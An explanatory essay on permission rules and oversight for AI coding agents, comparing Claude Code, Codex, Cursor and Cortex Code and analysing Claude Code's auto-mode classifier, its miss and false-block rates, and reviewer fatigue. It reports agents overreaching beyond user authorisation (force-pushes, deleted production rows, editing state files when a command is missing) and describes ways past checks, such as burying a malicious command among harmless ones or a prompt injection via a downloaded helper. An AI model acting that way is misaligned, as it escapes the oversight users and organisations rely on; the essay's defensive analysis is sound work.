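Security engineers faced conflicts between rules long before language models. XACML, an access-control standard that the industry body OASIS approved in 2003, lets a policy's author choose how to resolve such conflicts. Under its deny-overrides method, one applicable denial outweighs any number of permissions. The standard also has a permit-overrides method, so the author decides whether denials take priority.

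Amazon's cloud service distinguishes between two kinds of refusal. It generally refuses a request that no rule allows, and an administrator can change this by adding an allow rule. If a rule explicitly denies the request, adding an allow rule does nothing, and someone has to change the deny rule. Claude Code similarly distinguishes between an unlisted command, which the user can approve, and one that a deny rule forbids.

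Another approach builds the one-way limit into the credential that a program presents to a service. The best-known example is the macaroon, a token whose holder can add conditions but not remove them. A user could give an agent a macaroon that gives access to one folder until five o'clock. The agent could then pass a helper a copy restricted to one file in that folder, but neither the agent nor the helper could extend the deadline or use the macaroon to open another folder.

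*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* applies the same idea to a chain of agents. If *C*₁ is the set of actions open to the user, *C*₂ the set that the user gives the first agent, and so on down the chain, the last agent's effective authority is

*C* = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to every set, so it is off limits if any link in the chain lacks permission for it. This is the either-flags rule again. The design addresses the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them.

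Narrowing individual permissions does not control what an agent can do by combining them. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send email, but sending the file's contents to a stranger would be a serious breach. The five-plane design could take away an agent's right to send data outside the organisation once the agent has read something confidential. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list the lack of limits on combined actions among the main gaps in current systems.

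### How Codex, Cursor and Cortex Code compare

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, resolves conflicts between command rules much as Claude Code does. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, "forbidden" takes precedence over "prompt", and "prompt" overrides "allow". Codex splits simple compound commands into their parts and applies the strictest result to the whole command. An allow rule also lets a command run outside the sandbox, a set of limits the operating system places on the files and network connections a command can reach.

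Codex handles files differently: according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a more specific entry overrides a broader one, so a user can deny access to a documents folder but allow access to one project inside it. A denial takes precedence only when both entries are for the same path. This avoids the problem with `aws s3 ls`, but a reader must check for narrower entries to know what a broad denial protects.

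OpenAI's *Managed configuration* gives Codex administrators something close to an escalate-only right over commands. Their mandatory rules may require a prompt before a command runs or forbid the command, but may not allow it, and users cannot override these rules. However, if an administrator distributes the rules through OpenAI's cloud service and Codex can neither download them nor find a valid saved copy, it runs without them. Administrators can also install rules directly on each machine. Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit when it cannot fetch the organisation's current policy.

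Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs hooks from a project or from the user's home folder, according to its documentation. On Enterprise plans, its cloud agents also run hooks that the organisation manages. In a post on the company's forum, *Support authoritative allow, deny, and ask verdicts from hooks*, a user called ragnoroct complained that only a hook's refusals had any real effect. A reply called this a bug and confirmed that "only deny is respected" for the type of hook in question.

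According to a reply in another thread, *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected*, a hook's approval does not override the user's approval settings for external tools, and Cursor does not enforce a hook's request to ask before a shell command. It is unclear from either thread whether Cursor has since fixed the bug. While it lasted, users had an unintended one-way override. The missing "ask" was probably the worse fault, because a team that wanted a person to check certain commands had to either block them completely or risk their running unchecked.

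Snowflake, a data company, makes the agent Cortex Code. Its *Managed settings (organization policy)* separates settings that the organisation enforces from defaults that users may change. Snowflake also gives examples of hooks that block changes to production files or automatically approve read-only tools.

| Agent | How it resolves conflicts | What an organisation can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Rules that members cannot loosen |
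| Codex, commands | The strictest rule wins | Rules that ask or forbid, but never allow |
| Codex, files | The most specific path wins | Bans on reading chosen files |
| Cursor | A hook can block; its approval does not replace the user's settings | Hooks for cloud agents on Enterprise plans |
| Cortex Code | Hooks can block or approve | Enforced settings, alongside optional defaults |

A product may not behave as its documentation describes. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warned that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on a computer however it was configured, although OpenAI's documentation described a way to limit this. An organisation should therefore test its important denials on its own machines, and again after updates.

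Joshi's tests of Crewroom, the author's own harness, show that even the basic order of checks can be hard to get right. Crewroom did not meet the requirement to settle prohibitions before consulting the permission mode, a hook, an automatic checker or the user. It did pass a separate test, which checked that no later step could turn a refusal into permission. These results cover one program assessed by its own author, so they don't give a failure rate for other agents.

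### The costs of strict rules

A denial that is too broad can lead users to loosen far more than they need to. Suppose a developer needs one harmless command every day, but her organisation's rule blocks the whole family of commands it belongs to. If she cannot get a narrow exception, she may move the work to another agent with fewer restrictions. If she keeps getting needless prompts instead, she may approve whole groups of commands in advance or choose a mode without prompts. Cohen and colleagues similarly worried that probation officers might manipulate scores if they could no longer override them.

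There is little direct evidence for this in agents. Joshi reports one observation of harmless approval requests pushing people towards a permissive mode. But such modes are readily available. Claude Code has one that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a Codex option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and labels it "not recommended".

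An administrator can disable the Claude Code mode for everyone, and a user can disable it for herself to guard against her own impatience. Joshi suggests another remedy for users tired of answering prompts, a permissive mode that drops the prompts but keeps the sandbox and the firmest prohibitions.

Rules that match the text of a command also provide less protection than they seem to. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a command covers the form that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule helps prevent ordinary mistakes, but an organisation should not rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

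A sandbox is stronger because it limits what a command can reach, however the command is written. It also reduces the need for prompts, so when a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, most commands inside it run without one by default, even if the user has a general rule to ask about every command. A rule to ask about a particular command still produces a prompt. The user loses some control over individual commands but gets a firmer limit on the damage they can do.

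### Who keeps the power to loosen?

In most of these systems, the user can loosen her own or her project's rules. How much she allows depends on how broad a rule she accepts. Approving `git log` covers commands that display a project's history, while approving `git` covers every Git command, including those that delete work. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the option would permit.

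Users do not always decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, then approved many actions that went beyond their original request. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so it restricts the agent only if the user is willing to refuse later.

Administrators can loosen managed rules, but they may not learn when a rule is wrong. Blocked commands create a selective labels problem because no one sees what would have happened had they run, and a member who needed a blocked command may find another tool instead of complaining. The member's only legitimate remedy is a referral to someone who can change the rule. Joshi wants every refusal to name its source, so that the member knows whether to edit their own settings or contact the administrator. Codex lets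 rule writers attach a reason to each rule, and OpenAI advises them to suggest an alternative when they forbid a command.

Less visibly, the vendor can change what an existing rule covers by releasing an update. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a rule denying the whole web-fetching tool also stopped Claude from reading artifacts, which are pages it publishes on Anthropic's website. The rule no longer covers them, so blocking those pages now requires a different rule. That version also extended some other deny rules to more files. Users' settings stayed the same in both cases, just as ICE's officers kept the same formal right to release people after an update removed release from their tool's recommendations.

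Anthropic also fixes some permissions in the product. Users cannot edit the built-in list of commands that Claude Code treats as read-only, though they can add rules that require approval for those commands or deny them. Users also cannot deny the EndConversation tool while any other tool remains available.

The agent should have the least power to loosen its own limits. Surapani and colleagues treat language models as unreliable judges of what they are authorised to do, so the permission system should evaluate a model's output and never accept it as authorisation. In Claude Code, instructions to the model can influence what it attempts, but the surrounding program enforces the rules. Joshi adds that a harness should keep saved approvals where the model cannot write, since the model could otherwise approve its own requests.

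An agent can still influence its limits by suggesting changes. When Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox, it may propose a rule allowing similar commands in the future. OpenAI tells users to check the suggestion carefully before accepting it. A user who accepts rules she doesn't understand is in effect letting the agent set some of its own permissions.

An agent that is allowed to do something need not be allowed to let other agents do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions" that specify which rights an agent may pass on. An agent may be competent to update a customer database but unable to judge whether another agent is trustworthy. A company could let it make the updates itself but require a person to approve giving any other agent the same access.

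## Should a model approve an agent's actions instead of a person?

A rule that makes an agent ask first protects the user only if she reads the request before approving it. Claude Code now defaults to auto mode instead, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions and the user sees few prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for several plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

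In this section, escalating an action means blocking it or holding it for a person's approval. De-escalating means letting a stopped action run.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code applies most of the user's permission rules before it runs the classifier. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because an agent could do almost anything under them. It approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder without review. The classifier checks nearly everything else and by default blocks actions such as deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk and force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

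Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes a two-stage check. A fast filter, told to lean towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. The action is blocked only if both stages flag it, a both-flag rule with the usual trade-off. Anthropic reports that adding the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary calls but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

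In that design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot argue for a bad command, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. Withholding the explanations may also keep the classifier from repeating the agent's mistakes, but both are normally Claude models, and related models tend to make the same errors.

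When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

### What authority the user keeps

Anthropic's configuration guide separates soft blocks from hard blocks. The user can lift a soft block by telling Claude exactly what it may do. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. The permission normally covers only one action.

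No message from the user can lift a hard block, such as the built-in one on sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To go ahead, she must leave auto mode or run the command herself. In her settings, she can also replace the built-in list of hard blocks, but she cannot remove any that her organisation has added.

A user can tighten the limits with a less precise instruction than she needs to loosen them. If she types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction, even if Claude decides that any condition she set for lifting it has been met. But the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a deny rule is more reliable. An ask rule restores the approval prompt for chosen commands, as long as Claude writes them in the usual form.

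In principle, the user can allow or block nearly any action, but she mostly hears about the ones the classifier stops. She can prevent an action the classifier allows only if she wrote a rule in advance or happens to be watching. She therefore has real authority over mistaken blocks and dangers she foresaw, but very little over harmful actions the classifier misses.

According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), a change to Claude Code on 30 October narrowed users' right to approve blocked actions. They can no longer approve an action from the list of recent blocks if they can't read the whole call, for instance because their terminal window is too short. They lose little real authority, since they could not have judged such a call properly.

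### How many dangerous commands do people stop?

Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

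| Who stopped the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both | 137 |
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

These figures show what each one-way right would do if a person worked alongside the classifier. If she could only add blocks, a command would be blocked when either she or the classifier blocked it, and the number of blocked commands would rise from 937 to 943. If she could only approve commands the classifier had blocked, a command would stay blocked only when she agreed with the block, and the number would fall to 137, fewer than the testers blocked by themselves.

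The testers added so little partly because they tended to notice the same commands as the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the missed commands instead of six.

People would probably judge a command differently if they knew what the classifier had decided, but both totals assume they wouldn't. Seeing a block might make them look harder. If that led them to uphold half of the classifier's blocks, about 469 dangerous commands would stay stopped, which is far more than 137 but still only half of what the classifier stops alone. A person who can only add blocks might instead check less carefully because the classifier has already checked, and find fewer than six more.

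The calculation is also one-sided because it included only dangerous commands, so a right to lift blocks could only do harm. A test would have to include harmless actions to show the benefit of that right, which is to allow harmless actions that were blocked.

People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, because the testers who got through the most prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

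### Evidence from ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. Many of these rejections may concern taste or design, but they show that the same people read and object when asked about the direction of the work.

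By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. For users who were already avoiding prompts, auto mode adds a check. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because prompt fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

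Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It used a model to grade how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

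This comparison points the same way as the tester study but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the share of flagged auto mode sessions with serious harm will look lower even if auto mode prevents no harm.

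### What the tester study leaves out

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

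The testers were also not protecting their own code. A developer whose database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to finish an exercise, and knows better which commands belong in the project. The study therefore probably understates what a careful owner would catch, though it may be more accurate for an owner who has already approved dozens of commands that afternoon.

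The largest gap in the comparison was the lack of data on false blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands and been useless. Anthropic's March figures partly fill this gap. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees. If errors are independent, a task of 200 such calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block, after which the agent usually has to retry.

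Even a low rate of false blocks can teach users to ignore the classifier, much as clinicians learn to dismiss drug alerts. Suppose again that one call in 1,000 is dangerous. At the March error rates, 10,000 calls would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 false ones. A user who approved every blocked action would be right five times in six.

The study's dangerous commands came from the researchers, while a real agent usually does damage by overreaching on a genuine task. The 17% miss rate in the March tests came from only 52 cases of Claude overreaching in this way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission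 to force-push.

Anthropic's prompt injection tests provide limited evidence about the classifier, because the models themselves accounted for almost all of the resistance. Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Willison describes an attack that might still work, in which the agent follows a project's instructions to download a helper program before running its tests, and the program steals data.

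### An independent test on vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope. The test covered 253 agent actions that changed something. By the counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode stopped 27 of those. It also stopped 22 of the 111 authorised actions, so nearly half of its blocks were mistakes.

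| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands (August) | 11% | Not measured |
| Claude's own overreach (March) | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary calls |
| Vague requests, actions the classifier reviewed (April) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Vague requests, all actions (April) | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The last two rows come from deliberately hard cases, so they are not forecasts for normal work. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested a spring version of auto mode, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects.

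One weakness probably remains, because most edits to files inside the project still go through without review, according to the current documentation. The classifier never saw 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits of this kind, and the published rates imply that these edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent lacked the usual command for a job, it often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Manual mode would have asked the user about these edits.

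Nobody gave the same cases to people, so it is unclear whether asking a person would have helped. But a user who asks an agent to delete old branches knows which ones she meant, while the classifier has only the wording of her request, which was not enough to decide these cases. Her extra knowledge can make her a useful reviewer if someone asks her the right question.

### Can more human review make an agent less safe?

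If people tire, each unnecessary prompt makes them worse at the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a program that scores the risk of each action, sends those above a threshold to a person and lets the rest run. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then gets worse with each one. After *ℓ* reviews, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

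*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions and varied how many went to the reviewer. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% after 65.

| Reviews before she tires | Safest share to send her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
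| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, letting some actions run unreviewed was safer than sending the reviewer all of them. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious command among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

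Turan says that this is a simulation and that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or a block, whereas most of a coding agent's actions are harmless. The best share to send to a person would presumably be much lower there.

Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that Turan's model overestimates human reviewers. It assumes that a reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue made them worse, but they were already missing most dangerous commands before they had time to tire, so showing people fewer prompts of the same kind would help only a little.

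Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage also builds up over months. A developer who approves an agent's work writes less code and investigates fewer problems herself, so she loses the knowledge she needs to judge that work. They add that if companies train models on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later models will produce more of them.

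They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and do nothing about long shifts. The third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on people's ratings passes the raters' weaknesses on to the model.

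Their argument is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. They propose remedies such as breaks, regular practice without AI and rotation between tasks, but do not test them on people supervising agents.

Auto mode fits their recommendation to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. It could also make the loss of skill worse. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code hands a difficult case to a user who may not have looked at the work for an hour. She then has to decide whether the classifier is wrong, knowing less about the task than if she had followed it throughout.

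### Which decisions should stay with people?

A model should approve routine commands. People clicking to approve them would be a better check only if the tester study were wrong by a wide margin, and many users had stopped clicking anyway. But the work must be able to tolerate an occasional miss, because the classifier let some dangerous or unauthorised actions through in the tester study, Anthropic's March tests and the independent test.

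People should decide what a vague request covers, because the classifier did worst on these cases and the user has information it lacks. Asking "Do you mean the 12 branches on the shared server too?" or having the user approve a plan before work starts would make better use of that information than a prompt showing a long delete command. The classifier still has to check each action afterwards, because an agent may depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers tend to assume it won't.

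People should also decide how much risk is acceptable. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as different reviewers might. It labelled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. More accurate software cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is partly about what the organisation is willing to lose. The organisation has to make that choice and write it into rules that neither the agent nor the classifier can loosen.

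The remaining decisions are rare, serious and irreversible actions, such as a change to a live payment system. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A person should review these actions in addition to the classifier, not instead of it. But according to the documented order of checks, Claude Code sends an action that matches an ask rule to the user, and the classifier apparently never checks it. If the user reviews it no better than the testers did, the ask rule replaces a check that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands with one that catches 14%.

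A safer design would run the classifier first and show the user its verdict only after she had recorded her own. If both approved, the action would run. If only the classifier objected, she could still go ahead, but she would have to name the exact action and its target, as she does now to lift a soft block. This would let her override false blocks while making it hard to dismiss a correct one by reflex.

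An organisation can test whether its own staff are worth asking by planting errors of both kinds, as it could with other reviewers. Anthropic's study offers a safe way to do this with agents, because it changed only the text of a prompt and nothing dangerous could run whatever the tester answered.
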